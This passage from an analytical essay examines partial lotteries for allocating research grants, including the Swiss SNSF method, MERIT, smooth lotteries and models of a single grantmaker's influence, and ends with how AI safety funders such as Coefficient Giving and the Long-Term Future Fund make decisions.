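|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 80% | 15% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 1.25 | 1 to 1 | Funded |
| B | 15% | 65% | 15% | 5% | 0% | 0% | 2.10 | 2 to 2 | Funded |
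| C | 5% | 15% | 35% | 30% | 15% | 0% | 3.35 | 3 to 4 | Draw |
| D | 0% | 5% | 30% | 45% | 15% | 5% | 3.85 | 3 to 4 | Draw |
| E | 0% | 0% | 15% | 15% | 55% | 15% | 4.70 | 4 to 5 | Rejected |
| F | 0% | 0% | 0% | 5% | 15% | 80% | 5.75 | 6 to 6 | Rejected |

The expected rank of C is

$$0.05 \times 1 + 0.15 \times 2 + 0.35 \times 3 + 0.30 \times 4 + 0.15 \times 5 = 3.35$$

C has the third-best expected rank, so the provisional funding line is at 3.35. The intervals of A and B end before the line, and those of E and F begin after it. Only the intervals of C and D cross it, so these two draw lots for the last place.

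The choice of a 50% interval has a large effect on who enters the draw. An 80% interval for E would run from 3 to 6, which would bring E into the draw and reduce each entrant's chance to a third. With a 95% interval, B, C, D and E would compete for two places, and B would go from a certain grant to an even chance without any reviewer changing a score.

Statistics cannot determine how wide the interval should be. Heyard and colleagues call their 50% interval a political choice, made to keep the draws small because lotteries are controversial. With this interval, the funder decides some proposals without a draw despite considerable doubt about where they rank. For example, it rejects E outright, although E has a 15% chance of belonging in the top three.

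### Results from two calls in 2020

Heyard and colleagues applied the method to the Postdoc.Mobility call of February 2020, which received 181 applications. The panels discussed 79 of these and had 32 places left for them.

| Panel | Submitted | Discussed | Places | Draw group |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Humanities | 23 | 11 | 4 | None |
| Social sciences | 38 | 18 | 7 | None |
| Biology | 35 | 18 | 8 | None |
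| Medicine | 35 | 14 | 7 | 4 proposals for 2 places |
| Science, technology, engineering and mathematics | 50 | 18 | 6 | 4 proposals for 2 places |

These are the method's recommendations for that call, not a record of the draws the panels held. The method would have drawn lots for four of the 32 places, in only two of the five panels. In the other three, a clear gap separated the rejected proposals' intervals from the funding line.

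The draw was smaller still in a large call. Heyard and colleagues also ranked 353 Project Funding proposals from April 2020, of which the SNSF could fund 106. When Goldberg and colleagues applied the Swiss rule to these data, 28% of the proposals qualified for funding outright and 3.7% went into a draw with a 54% chance of success. Thirteen proposals would therefore have competed for seven grants, and chance would have decided about 7% of the awards.

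That 7% is not directly comparable with the 59% in the Australian resampling study, which counts every funded proposal that fell below the funding line in even one resample. Still, a funder that gave as much weight to reviewers' disagreement as the Australian study did would need a far larger draw than the SNSF's.

The Swiss intervals may also be too narrow, because the model estimates uncertainty from differences between votes within a panel. Members vote after hearing the same two referees present the proposal and discussing it together. If this discussion moves everyone's opinion of proposal $i$ by $d_i$, the model cannot separate $d_i$ from $\theta_i$ and counts the shift as quality.

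With $m$ members, individual variance $\sigma^2$ and variance $\sigma_d^2$ from the discussion, the variance of the panel's average around a proposal's true quality is

$$\frac{\sigma^2}{m} + \sigma_d^2$$

but the votes reveal only the first part. Suppose nine members differ by about half a point (a standard deviation of 0.5), and another panel's discussion would typically have moved them all by 0.3 points. The average would then look accurate to within about 0.17 points when the real figure is 0.34, so the interval ought to be twice as wide. The Swiss data cannot show how large $\sigma_d$ is, because no second panel scored the same proposals. But the results of the mock NIH panels suggest that it could be substantial.

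### Why a funder that trusts its model need not draw

The SNSF justifies drawing lots by pointing to uncertainty about which proposals are better. Goldberg and colleagues object that uncertainty alone is not a reason to randomise. They prove that if a funder has a complete probability model of quality and scores, and wants to maximise the expected value of its choices, some fixed rule always does at least as well as any lottery.

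The proof is short. Once the scores are in, the funder can use the model to calculate the expected value of each possible selection. There are finitely many selections, so at least one of them has the highest value. A lottery picks among selections with certain probabilities, and its own expected value is the average of theirs, weighted by those probabilities. An average cannot exceed the largest number in it, so the funder can do at least as well by choosing the best selection outright. In symbols, if the lottery picks selection $S$ with probability $q_S$ and $V(S)$ is the expected value of $S$ given the scores, then

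$$\sum_S q_S V(S) \leq \max_S V(S)$$

In the example with six proposals, suppose the funder wants to fund as many of the true top three as possible. The probability of being in the top three is 100% for A, 95% for B, 55% for C, 35% for D and 15% for E. Funding A, B and C therefore yields an expected 2.50 of the top three. Drawing lots between C and D lowers this to 2.40, and the larger draw with a 95% interval lowers it to 2.00. Drawing lots between C and D lowers the expected number because it gives them equal chances even though the funder knows C is more likely to be in the top three.

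Choosing between proposals by lot loses no expected value if their expected values are exactly equal. Proposals with overlapping intervals can still differ in expected value, although the SNSF describes its draws as decisions between proposals of equal quality. The loss is small when the draw is small. In calls that Goldberg and colleagues simulated from the kind of model the SNSF uses, the Swiss draw selected about as many of the best proposals as a fixed ranking by expected rank.

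The theorem applies only to the value of the selected proposals, not to other aims a funder may have, such as a fair procedure or less influence for any one person. It also requires the funder to believe its model, which few funders have good grounds to do. Goldberg and colleagues note that such models have done poorly at correcting real reviewers' scores, and that nobody knows the true quality of the proposals, so a funder can't check its model.

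### MERIT

For funders that don't trust a full model, Goldberg and colleagues propose a lottery called MERIT, short for Maximin Efficient Randomized Interval Top-k. It requires only an interval for each proposal's quality. The intervals could come from a statistical model, from the lowest and highest scores, or from leaving out one reviewer at a time. If one proposal's interval lies wholly above another's, the funder treats it as better. If the intervals overlap, either proposal could be better, and the funder doesn't assign a probability to each possibility.

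This leaves a set $\Sigma$ of rankings that are consistent with the intervals. For $k$ grants, MERIT chooses each proposal's chance $p_i$ to solve

$$\max_{p}\ \min_{\sigma \in \Sigma}\ \sum_{i} p_i \, \mathbb{1}\{\sigma(i) \leq k\}$$

where $\sigma(i)$ is the rank of proposal $i$ and the chances add up to $k$. The sum is the expected number of truly top-$k$ proposals that the funder selects. The formula can be read as a game against an opponent who sees the funder's chances and then picks the worst ranking that the intervals allow. If the funder chose a fixed set, the opponent would declare as many as possible of the other proposals to be the best ones. Spreading the chances protects against that. A final adjustment ensures that the funder never selects a proposal while passing over one that is clearly better, which can happen in a threshold lottery.

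In the example, A and B are clearly the top two. The intervals for C and D overlap, and E's interval touches both at rank 4, so any of the three could be third. MERIT therefore gives C, D and E a one-third chance each.

| Rule | Chance for C | Chance for D | Chance for E | Top three selected, on average under the model | Top three selected, worst ranking the intervals allow |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
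| Fund by expected rank | 100% | 0% | 0% | 2.50 | 2.00 |
| Swiss draw | 50% | 50% | 0% | 2.40 | 2.00 |
| MERIT | 33% | 33% | 33% | 2.30 | 2.33 |

The Swiss draw gives up some expected value without improving the worst case, because E might be the true third-best proposal but has no chance of winning. MERIT gives up slightly more expected value but does improve the worst case. In the table, MERIT's worst case is better than its average because the 50% intervals rule out any ranking with B below the top three, although the model gives that a 5% chance. The worst case covers only rankings that the intervals permit, so MERIT with narrow intervals offers less protection than its name suggests.

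Goldberg and colleagues tested MERIT on data from the Swiss call of April 2020 and from the NeurIPS 2024 and ICLR 2025 conferences. In the worst case, it selected a share of the top proposals up to 19 percentage points larger than the Swiss rule did. MERIT is designed to maximise this worst-case share, so only the size of the gap is informative. More reassuringly, MERIT matched the Swiss method on average in simulations based on the Swiss model, where the Swiss method should have had an advantage. It also handled more than 10,000 candidates in under five minutes on a laptop.

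For the real Swiss proposals, the choice of intervals mattered much more than the choice of rule, so whoever decides how to calculate the intervals largely determines how much is left to chance. With the SNSF's own intervals, MERIT put 3.4% of proposals into a draw with even odds, and the Swiss rule did almost the same. When Goldberg and colleagues instead built the intervals by filling in each missing vote with the lowest and the highest possible score, 27% of proposals entered the draw under both rules, and most of them won.

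### When one score changes everyone's odds

In a band lottery, one reviewer's choice between a 4 and a 5 can still change a proposal's chances abruptly, though a draw should make that choice less important. *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2026) gives an example with two awards for eight proposals. The best proposal wins outright and the next two have a 50% chance each. One reviewer then raises the fourth-best proposal's score by a point, which brings it into the draw. Its chance rises from zero to a third, and the other two drop from a half to a third.

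An ordinary funding line is even more sensitive to small changes, since a tiny change near the line can turn a certain rejection into a certain grant. But the Swiss rule has another weakness, because the line's position depends on the estimate for a single proposal. If that estimate falls slightly, the line moves and can fall within many other proposals' intervals. Goldberg and colleagues (2025) constructed an extreme case in which a tiny change to one of ten proposals turned three certain awards into a draw among all ten.

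Extra money can have a similar effect. When Goldberg and colleagues raised the number of grants in the Swiss data from 89 to 90, some proposals' chance of winning fell from 75% to 52%. The additional grant moved the funding line down the ranking to a point where more intervals crossed it, so more proposals entered the draw for the remaining places. MERIT has this fault too. Applicants would find it hard to accept that their odds fell because the funder had more to spend.

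The 2026 paper examines how much a one-point change to a single review can alter the lottery. It uses conference papers accepted at NeurIPS and ICLR and simulates choosing 10% of them for a longer talk. The worst one-point change could alter a conference paper's chance of selection by more than 0.3 under either the Swiss rule or MERIT. The 2026 paper reports that jumps of this size also occur in the Swiss grant data. These results show the effect of the worst change, not a typical one. The intervals were also built by leaving out one reviewer at a time, so the results do not measure how stable the SNSF's actual procedure is.

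Their remedy is to let a proposal's chance rise gradually with its score. In what they call the Clipped Linear Lottery, a proposal with average score $u_i$, on a scale from 0 to 1, wins with probability

$$p_i = \min\{1, \max\{0,\ w u_i + b\}\}$$

The funder chooses the slope $w$, and $b$ is whatever number makes the probabilities add up to the number of grants. A steep slope makes the draw close to an ordinary ranking, and a flat one makes it close to a pure lottery.

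For example, a funder might have two grants to award and four proposals with average scores of 0.2, 0.4, 0.7 and 0.9. With a slope of 2, $b$ must be −0.6, and the proposals' chances are 0%, 20%, 80% and 100%. If the second proposal's average rises to 0.5, $b$ becomes −0.7 and the chances become 0%, 30%, 70% and 100%, so no proposal's chance changes by more than ten percentage points.

Drawing capsules from a bowl works only when the odds are equal. If they are unequal, the funder can use a single random number. It lays the proposals' chances end to end along a line whose length is the number of grants. It then picks a random point between 0 and 1 and funds the proposal at that point, the one a unit further on, and so on to the end of the line. In the example, the line is two units long. The first unit covers the two middle proposals, with chances of 20% and 80%, so one of them always wins,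 with the right odds. The second unit covers the certain winner.

Smoothness costs some quality. For $k$ grants and $n$ proposals, the total score of the selected proposals falls short of the best possible total by at most

$$\frac{k(1 - k/n)}{4w}$$

on average over the draw. In the example this limit is 0.125, and the actual loss is 0.06, with an expected total of 1.54 instead of 1.6. Goldberg and colleagues prove that no equally smooth lottery can guarantee a much smaller loss. If the funder accepts 10% of proposals, the guarantee of any alternative can be at most 10% better, unless the funder demands an extremely flat lottery.

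The method assumes that a one-point difference means the same everywhere on the scale, an assumption MERIT does not need. It can also fund a proposal that scored 0.4 and pass over one that scored 0.7, even if the funder is certain which is better. Any rule that always respects clear differences must have sharp edges, because a tiny change in scores can make two proposals on either side of the line swap places. A funder therefore has to choose between accepting sharp edges and sometimes funding a clearly weaker proposal over a stronger one. Goldberg and colleagues have not studied how real reviewers or applicants respond to a smooth lottery.

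A gentle slope also limits how much one reviewer can change an applicant's chance of funding. If ten people score a proposal and one of them changes her score from 0 to 1, the average rises by 0.1, and with a slope of 2 the chance of funding rises by at most 20 percentage points. A grantmaker who is the only reviewer can still move a proposal from certain rejection to certain funding.

### Leniency and taste in the Swiss model

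The Swiss model corrects for how strict or generous each panel member usually is. Suppose nine members each give two proposals a 4. A strict tenth member, who usually scores a point below the others, gives the first proposal a 3 but does not vote on the second because of a conflict of interest. The simple averages are 3.9 and 4.0, so the second proposal ranks higher only because she did not vote on it. The model estimates how strict she is from her other votes and removes most of this difference.

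The SNSF has reason to adjust for reviewers' leniency. In the social sciences panel of February 2020, one member was clearly more critical than the rest and another gave the highest scores on average. Members of the medicine panel also differed a good deal. In Goldberg and colleagues' simulations, where most reviewers saw a small part of the pool, ranking by raw averages did much worse than every method that adjusted for leniency.

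Correcting for leniency does not remove a panel member's preference for certain topics. Suppose a panel scores equal numbers of theoretical and experimental proposals. One member gives every theoretical proposal a 5 and every experimental one a 3, while her nine colleagues give them all a 4. Her average is also 4, so the model estimates her leniency as zero and corrects nothing, yet her votes put every theoretical proposal 0.2 points ahead of every experimental one. In a close contest, that could decide which proposals win outright, enter the draw or lose.

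The grantmaker's preference is absorbed into $\lambda_{ij}$ and $\varepsilon_{ij}$, which the model assumes vary independently between proposals. Because she gives each proposal only one score, the model cannot separate the two terms, and in all five fellowship panels the credible interval for the variance of $\lambda_{ij}$ extended to zero. Her unusual scores widen the proposals' intervals a little, which may bring a few more proposals into the draw, but the proposals in the draw keep the advantage or disadvantage she gave them.

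If the whole panel shares her preference, the model counts it as quality, and the intervals are narrow because the votes agree. The panel's favourites win outright and few proposals enter a draw, so chance matters least when the shared preference is strongest.

A funder could extend the model to estimate individual members' tastes. If $t_i$ is 1 for theoretical proposals and −1 for experimental ones, adding a term $\gamma_j t_i$ would estimate how far member $j$ favours theory compared with her colleagues. In the example, $\gamma_j$ would be about 1 for her, and subtracting the term would put the two kinds of proposal level again. Heyard and colleagues mention that the model can adjust for reviewers' characteristics but did not include a term for topics. The funder would have to label the topics before seeing any scores, and each member would have to score several proposals of each kind.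 If she favoured theory because she had correctly judged that year's theoretical proposals to be better, the correction would also remove the effect of her expertise.

All of these corrections require several people to score the same proposals. If a fund gives each application to only one grantmaker, it can estimate her leniency only by assuming that her applications are as good on average as her colleagues'. It can estimate her taste only by assuming the same about each kind of proposal she receives. If she is the fund's only grantmaker, there is nobody to compare her with, so the model cannot separate her preferences from the quality of the proposals.

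## How far a draw can limit one person's preferences

A draw can limit a lone grantmaker's influence even when nobody can tell whether her choices reflect her preferences or the quality of the proposals. But it also makes no use of what she knows. The political theorist Peter Stone, the philosopher Shahar Avin, the statistician Kevin Gross and the biologist Carl Bergstrom have all given reasons to accept that drawback. None of them calculates how much influence a draw removes, but a simple model gives a rough estimate.

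### Keeping bad reasons out

*Three Arguments for Lotteries* (Stone, 2010) examines the claims that a draw is right when reasons cannot settle a choice, that it is fair and that it improves incentives. Stone concludes that all three arguments depend on what he calls the sanitizing effect of lotteries. A draw uses no reasons, so bad reasons cannot affect the result.

Stone's book *The Luck of the Draw* (2011) applies the idea to two situations. In the first, several people have equally strong claims to something that can't be divided, and Stone argues that justice requires a fair lottery. In the second, there are good reasons for choosing one option over another, but bad reasons are likely to outweigh them. He thinks this best justifies the Athenian practice of filling public offices by lot. The Athenians gave up the chance to choose the ablest candidate so that corruption and partisanship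 could not influence the choice.

A draw among 42 sound proposals loses nothing if a fund's criteria cannot separate them, but if the proposals do differ, the draw discards real information as a precaution. According to a review of Stone's book in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Stone's test for a lottery is whether the bad reasons it excludes outweigh the good ones. This is sensible, but a funder still has to do the weighing. Goldberg and colleagues proved that a funder who trusts its own probabilities never gains expected value from a draw, so the precaution makes most sense for a funder who distrusts the person supplying the judgments.

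A draw is only one way to decide when a grantmaker runs out of reasons to prefer one proposal to another. *Non-Reasoned Decision-Making* (Stone, 2014) distinguishes picking, randomising, deferring and judging, and holds that each may be appropriate in different circumstances. These options differ greatly for a fund worried about individual influence, because a grantmaker who simply picks among tied proposals may think she is choosing arbitrarily when she is following her own taste.

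The legal scholar Adrian Vermeule (2012), in his review of the book, objects that Stone overlooks cases where people disagree about which reasons are good. This matters for grantmaking because a liking for mathematical work is not a bad reason in the way a bribe is, and another competent person may not share it. Vermeule suggests that people who disagree in this way might all accept a lottery as their second choice.

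That is plausible, but they can often do better. In the invented fund, two grantmakers each want 12 of the 42 sound proposals, and their lists overlap by about 3.4. A draw would give each 3.4 of her favourites on average. If they instead funded the proposals they both wanted and split the other places equally, each would get about 7.7, so both should prefer the split. A draw is a more attractive compromise when they can't both take part, for instance because the fund employs one grantmaker at a time.

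### Protecting unorthodox research

In *Centralised Funding and Epistemic Exploration*, Avin uses a simulation to examine what a field loses when reviewers fund only what they recognise. The simulation represents a research topic as a grid with hills at random places. Each square is a possible project, neighbouring squares are similar projects, and a square's height is the value of its results. Grants last two to seven years. When a grant ends, the researcher adds the square's height to the field's total and tries to move to the highest adjacent square. To continue, she has to compete with newcomers who propose projects at random places. About one candidate in five succeeds.

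Avin compared several funding rules over 50 simulated years. An ideal funder knows every height and chooses the highest candidates. Simulated peer review chooses the highest candidates that reviewers can see, which are those within two squares of a present or past project. A lottery chooses at random among all candidates. Triage, a mixed rule, gives half the grants to the highest visible candidates and distributes the other half by lot among candidates the reviewers cannot see.

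The heights change as research proceeds. Repeating a finished project is worth nothing, and a major discovery lowers the value of similar projects and raises a new hill elsewhere. On grids of 100 by 100 squares or more, the lottery did much better than peer review. With all these changes included, it did about as well as the ideal funder on large grids. Peer review kept funding work close to old projects, while the lottery kept admitting newcomers who could land on unexplored hills.

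The result depends heavily on how little the reviewers can see. Avin justifies the limit with a study by Boudreau and colleagues, in which proposals scored best when about half of their key terms were new to the literature, and scores fell steeply above 70%. But his rule is much harsher than a low score, because reviewers reject any project they can't see without considering its value. Each project reveals 21 squares and there is one researcher for every 200 squares, so at the start reviewers can see at most about a tenth of the grid and reject roughly nine in ten newcomers. Peer review improved when Avin let reviewers see further, although triage still did slightly better at four or five squares.

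Real reviewers seem to have some of this bias. Wang cites findings that evaluators give lower scores to work further from their own and that NIH renewal reviews appear to penalise researchers who change direction. Avin's explanation is that explorers matter more when a topic is large relative to its research community, but he did not test this when he compared grid sizes in his simulations, because he kept the number of researchers per square constant.

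The main difficulty in applying Avin's argument to a partial lottery is that his lottery has no screening. It needs none because every simulated project succeeds and all researchers are equally able. Real funders screen out weak proposals first, and if reviewers cannot recognise the value of unfamiliar work, they may reject it before the draw. A band lottery has the same problem, since it draws among proposals that reviewers understood well enough to score as fairly good. Avin's triage is almost the opposite, with scores used for familiar work and chance for work that reviewers can't judge. A funder persuaded by his argument would have to reserve some places for work that reviewers can't judge.

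Avin warns against basing policy directly on one idealised model, and acknowledges in *Policy Considerations for Random Allocation of Research Funds* (2018) that the models in this literature are fairly abstract. Sakamoto (2023), in *Is Lottery a Better Way of Resource Distribution than Baseline Funding*, built a more general version of the simulation to compare lotteries with baseline funding, which gives every scientist a small, steady sum. Baseline funding would also stop grantmakers from choosing among projects, but a small fund may not have enough money to pay everyone in its field a useful amount.

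### Spending less effort on applications

Gross and Bergstrom (2019), in *Contest models highlight inherent inefficiencies of scientific funding competitions*, are concerned with the time that applicants lose. They cite a survey in which faculty at leading US universities spent 8% of their total time, and 19% of their research time, on grant proposals. In their model, a researcher whose project has value $v$ chooses how strong a proposal to write, $x$, to maximise

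$$(v_0 + v)\,\eta(x) - (1-k)\,c(v,x)$$

Here $\eta(x)$ is the chance that a proposal of strength $x$ wins. The term $v_0$ is a private reward for winning, such as a promotion, and $c(v,x)$ is the research she could have done instead of writing. Writing also sharpens her ideas, which makes up for a share $k$ of that lost research. A strong proposal is easier to write for a good project, so the competition does help the funder find good projects.

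As money gets scarcer, researchers with good projects have to write stronger proposals to stay ahead. If reviewers make no mistakes, the researcher with the weakest funded project puts so much effort into writing that she gains nothing from applying, and researchers with better projects have to match the strength of her proposal. A private reward for winning makes this worse, because people work harder for the grant without improving the research it pays for. When few proposals can win, the programme can then take more from science than it adds.

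A threshold lottery offers only a chance at a grant, so applicants put less effort into applying. Gross and Bergstrom prove that its efficiency depends only on the share of proposals that enter the draw, regardless of how few of them win. The formulas for error-free reviewers give the size of the effect in their main example, where project values range from 0.25 to 1, a third of the effort of writing a proposal is recoverable, and there is no private reward.

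| Per funded project | Strict ranking, 15% funded | Draw among the best 45%, 15% funded |
|---|---|---|
| Average value of the research | 0.81 | 0.66 |
| Research lost to writing proposals | 0.63 | 0.38 |
| Net gain | 0.18 | 0.28 |

The draw funds less valuable projects, but the waste it avoids outweighs the lost value. Gross and Bergstrom did not fit their numbers to data, so the direction of the result is more informative than its size. They also find that a lottery with several tiers, where better proposals get better odds, falls between an ordinary competition and a single draw in both value and waste.

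Gross and Bergstrom's argument depends on applicants responding to the odds, but most respondents to New Zealand's Explorer survey did not. Two cases support their argument, though neither involved a lottery. The US National Science Foundation tried a two-stage process in two biology divisions without meaningfully reducing applicants' total work, and Australian researchers spent more time on proposals after their medical council halved the length of the form. Both cases suggest that applicants' effort depends more on the prize and the competition than on the format.

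Gross and Bergstrom also assume that the same people apply regardless of the procedure. At the British Academy, applications rose by about 70% under the draw, and the extra applications could use up the time the draw saves. *Peer Review, Program Officers and Science Funding* compares grant competition to a prisoner's dilemma, in which each scientist gains by submitting more proposals but all would be better off submitting fewer. An easier competition makes it more tempting to submit more, unless the funder limits the number of applications per person.

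The reviewers in this model make mistakes but have no personal preferences, so it provides no direct evidence about individual influence. One of the alternatives that Gross and Bergstrom suggest would increase that influence by letting program officers use some of the money to scout for promising researchers. This would save a lot of proposal writing, but they acknowledge that it could also favour people who are already successful and create new barriers for underrepresented groups.

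### Four ways to fund 20 proposals out of 100

Suppose one grantmaker scores 100 proposals, and her scores follow a normal distribution with an average of 0 and a standard deviation of 1. The fund can pay for 20. Under strict ranking, it funds the 20 highest-scoring proposals. A threshold lottery draws 20 from the top 60. A band lottery funds the top 10 outright and draws another 10 from the next 30.

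The average score in the top share $q$ of a normal distribution is

$$\frac{\varphi(c_q)}{q}, \qquad \varphi(c) = \frac{1}{\sqrt{2\pi}}\,e^{-c^2/2}$$

where $c_q$ is the cutoff for that share and $\varphi$ is the height of the normal curve. For the top 20, the cutoff is 0.842 and the height is 0.280, so the average score is $0.280/0.2 = 1.40$. For the top 60, the height at the cutoff is 0.386 and the average is $0.386/0.6 = 0.64$. A draw doesn't change that average, because every proposal in the pool has the same chance.

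In the band lottery, the top 10 proposals average $0.1755/0.1 = 1.76$ and the next 30 average $(0.386 - 0.1755)/0.3 = 0.70$. Each group receives half of the awards, so the funded proposals average 1.23.

Now suppose the grantmaker adds a small amount $d$ to the score of one proposal, whatever its merits. This changes its chance only if its honest score was just below a cutoff, which has a probability of about $\varphi(c)\,d$. Under strict ranking, crossing the cutoff raises the proposal's chance from 0 to 1, so the favour is worth $0.28d$ on average. In the threshold lottery, crossing the cutoff raises the chance only to a third, which makes the favour worth $0.386d/3 \approx 0.13d$. The band lottery has two cutoffs. Entering the draw adds a third and leaving it for an outright award adds two thirds, so the favour is worth

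$$\frac{0.386d}{3} + \frac{2 \times 0.1755d}{3} \approx 0.25d$$

A favour of 0.1 therefore adds 2.8 percentage points under strict ranking, 1.3 in the threshold lottery and 2.5 in the band lottery. An applicant who tailors a proposal slightly to the grantmaker's taste gains the same amounts.

In each case, the effect of a small favour is the share of proposals funded (0.2) times the average score of the winners. This is no coincidence. If $p(s)$ is the chance of funding for a proposal with score $s$, integration by parts gives

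$$E[p'(s)] = E[s\,p(s)]$$

for any rule that depends only on one person's normally distributed scores. The left side is the effect of a small favour per unit of $d$, and the right side is the average score of the winners multiplied by 0.2. So if a draw halves the effect of a lone grantmaker's small favours, it also halves the average score of the proposals she funds. No choice of bands or odds can avoid this.

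The band lottery does little to limit a grantmaker who favours one proposal heavily. If the grantmaker raises its score enough, the proposal goes straight into the top 10 and is certain to win, as it would be under strict ranking. In the threshold lottery, a higher score can only get the proposal into the draw, where it has a 33% chance.

### The cost in expected value

A lower average score matters only to the extent that scores predict a project's later worth. If the correlation between the two is 0.3, the expected worth of a funded project, in standard deviations above the average applicant, is 0.3 times its score. That gives $0.3 \times 1.40 = 0.42$ for strict ranking, 0.19 for the threshold lottery and 0.37 for the band lottery.

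Suppose the standard deviation of projects' worth equals their average worth. A funded project is then worth 1.42 times the average under strict ranking and 1.19 times the average under the threshold lottery. Compared with strict ranking, the threshold lottery loses 16% of the value of the 20 grants, or about three grants' worth. The band lottery loses 4%, or less than one grant's worth. With the much weaker correlation of 0.13 from Wang's rejected papers, the losses would be about 8% and 2%.

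### Adding two evaluators

The fund could also keep strict ranking and have three people score every proposal independently. If their intraclass correlation is 0.3, a typical value, the average of their scores has a variance of

$$\frac{1 + 2 \times 0.3}{3} = 0.53$$

and a standard deviation of 0.73. A favour of $d$ from one evaluator moves the average by $d/3$, or $0.46d$ in standard deviations of the average. Its effect on the chance of funding is $0.28 \times 0.46d \approx 0.13d$, the same as in the threshold lottery.

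But this fund still chooses the top 20 proposals, and it uses better scores to do so. If each evaluator's scores have a correlation of 0.3 with later worth, their average has a correlation of $0.3/0.73 = 0.41$. The expected worth of a funded project rises to 0.58, compared with 0.42 for one grantmaker's ranking and 0.19 for the threshold lottery.

The extra evaluators don't have to predict later worth as well as the first. The fund would do as well as with her strict ranking if their scores each had a correlation of at least 0.18 with later worth. Even if their scores predicted nothing, the fund would do about as well as with the threshold lottery.

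Average scores also do better than single reviewers' scores in real comparisons, as with Wang's rejected papers. In the analysis of a funding board's decisions that Wang cites, the average score had an area under the curve of 0.75, compared with 0.62 for a single reviewer's score.

The next table shows the chance of funding for a proposal of unknown quality when one evaluator favours it.

| Size of the favour, in standard deviations of one evaluator's scores | Strict ranking | Threshold lottery | Band lottery | Average of three evaluators |
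|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 20% | 20% | 20% | 20% |
| 0.5 | 37% | 26% | 34% | 27% |
| 1 | 56% | 30% | 52% | 35% |
| 2 | 88% | 33% | 83% | 53% |
| Unlimited | 100% | 33% | 100% | 100% |

Two extra evaluators limit moderate favours much better than a band lottery does. They don't stop an unlimited favour, but a real scale has a highest mark. If that mark is two standard deviations above the average, an evaluator who gives it to a proposal regardless of merit gives that proposal a 54% chance of funding. She can raise this to about 95% by giving every other proposal the lowest mark, though a funder would probably notice such scores. The funder could also rank proposals by the median of the three scores. This would cut her favourite's chance to roughly 60% even if she marked all the others down, but it would make the ranking somewhat less accurate.

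A threshold lottery makes more sense for small grants, because extra evaluators take up a larger share of the budget. Having two more people read 100 proposals adds 200 reviews, which would cost $60,000 at $300 each. That is 3% of the budget for 20 grants of $100,000, and three evaluators are clearly the better choice. For 20 grants of $10,000, it is 30%. The fund could instead spend the $60,000 on six more grants, choose all 26 by threshold lottery, and get almost the same total value as from 20 grants chosen by three evaluators.

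### Preferences that evaluators share

A grantmaker may favour a whole class of proposals, such as theoretical work. Suppose 50 of the 100 proposals are theoretical and 50 experimental, the two groups are equally good, and she scores theoretical proposals half a standard deviation higher. Without this preference, each group would win 10 grants on average. With it, theoretical proposals win an average of 13.4 grants under strict ranking, 13.0 in the band lottery and 11.6 in the threshold lottery. They also win 11.6 if her scores are averaged with those of two colleagues who don't favour either group.

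The last figure assumes that the other two evaluators do not share her preference, which is often false. Evaluators in a small field may have trained together or read the same work, and a grantmaker may choose colleagues who think as she does. If the other two share her preference at half strength, theory receives 13.1 grants, almost as many as when she decides alone. If they share it fully, theory receives 14.6, so three like-minded evaluators can influence the field more than one of them would alone.

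A threshold lottery still offsets some of the effect of a preference that all evaluators share. Suppose all available evaluators mark unfamiliar work down by one standard deviation, as Avin fears. An unfamiliar proposal that deserved a 20% chance of funding would have a 3% chance under one person's strict ranking, about 1% under the average of three, 4% in the band lottery and 8% in the threshold lottery. The chance stays well below 20% even in the threshold lottery because most unfamiliar proposals would still fail at the threshold.

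### Rare successes and the choice of applicants

The calculation of lost value assumed that projects' later value follows a normal distribution, but research may depend much more on rare successes. Suppose value follows a lognormal distribution in which the best 1% of projects account for a fifth of the total, and the logarithm of value has a correlation of 0.3 with the scores. The threshold lottery then loses 27% of the value that strict ranking would produce. The band lottery loses 6%, because it still funds the highest-scoring projects outright. Both losses would be smaller if evaluators tended to misjudge the most exceptional projects in particular.

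The model also treats the 100 applications and the size of the pool as fixed, although a grantmaker may influence both. Persuading someone to apply raises that person's chance from zero to about 20% on average under all four rules. In the threshold lottery, inflating an existing applicant's score adds at most 13 percentage points, so a grantmaker who wants more theory would do better to recruit another theorist.

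## How AI safety funders decide now, from their own accounts

AI safety funding is fairly close to the model in which one grantmaker scores every proposal. Hazell (2026), in *What it's like to be an AI safety grantmaker*, estimates that the equivalent of 30 to 60 full-time people worldwide investigate and recommend AI safety grants. He expects them to direct more than $1 billion in 2026, an average of at least $17 million to $33 million each. Hazell spent only 20 minutes on the headcount and has little confidence in it, but if there were twice as many grantmakers, each would still direct an average of at least $8 million a year.

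How much an individual grantmaker can do alone depends on the funder's procedure. Most public information about these procedures comes from the funders, their former staff and disappointed applicants.

### Coefficient Giving

Coefficient Giving, formerly Open Philanthropy, is by far the largest AI safety funder. Hazell, who worked on its AI governance team for two and a half years, says that a grantmaker reads a proposal, investigates it and writes a recommendation for senior staff to approve. She can't make a grant alone, but she can stop one much more easily, because a proposal she doesn't recommend may have nobody to argue for it. Hazell says the team regularly rejected or delayed plausibly good proposals because it had no time to evaluate them properly.

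Senior approval may also be a weak check on the proposals a grantmaker likes. Hazell writes that the people who approve grants often lack the time or context to investigate for themselves, so a big part of a grantmaker's job is to explain and argue for the good proposals.

A grantmaker can also shape the proposals she judges. She can ask for a bigger budget, a shorter grant or a different hire, or write up an idea for a new organisation and look for someone to found it. Jake Mendel, a grantmaker on the technical team quoted by Hazell, spends most of his time trying to attract better proposals. Coefficient Giving recently paused its open call for AI governance proposals, partly to free staff for this kind of work. As more of the money goes to projects that grantmakers asked for, their preferences have more effect before anyone applies.

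Hazell wrote the essay to persuade people to become grantmakers, and he was about to join another funder. He therefore had reason to stress how much a grantmaker can achieve, but less reason to invent the approval step or the backlog.

### The Long-Term Future Fund's scoring rule

The Long-Term Future Fund has published more about its method than the other funders here. It made small grants from 2017, many of them to individuals, and announced in 2026 that it was closing. EA Funds, which ran it, reports more than 820 grants totalling just under $35 million. EA Funds is part of the Centre for Effective Altruism (CEA), a charity that supports effective altruism, a movement to do the most good with limited resources.

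The Long-Term Future Fund's *What Does a Marginal Grant at LTFF Look Like?* (2023) explains the rule. The fund assigned each application to a lead evaluator, who weighed its benefits, drawbacks and cost and gave it a score from −5 to +5. Other fund managers could then add scores of their own. If $m$ managers scored an application and manager $j$ gave it $s_j$, the fund approved it when

$$\frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m} s_j > T$$

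The threshold $T$ was 2.0 until November 2022 and 2.5 from then until July 2023. By August 2023, when donations were low and applications were unusually good, it was 2.9.

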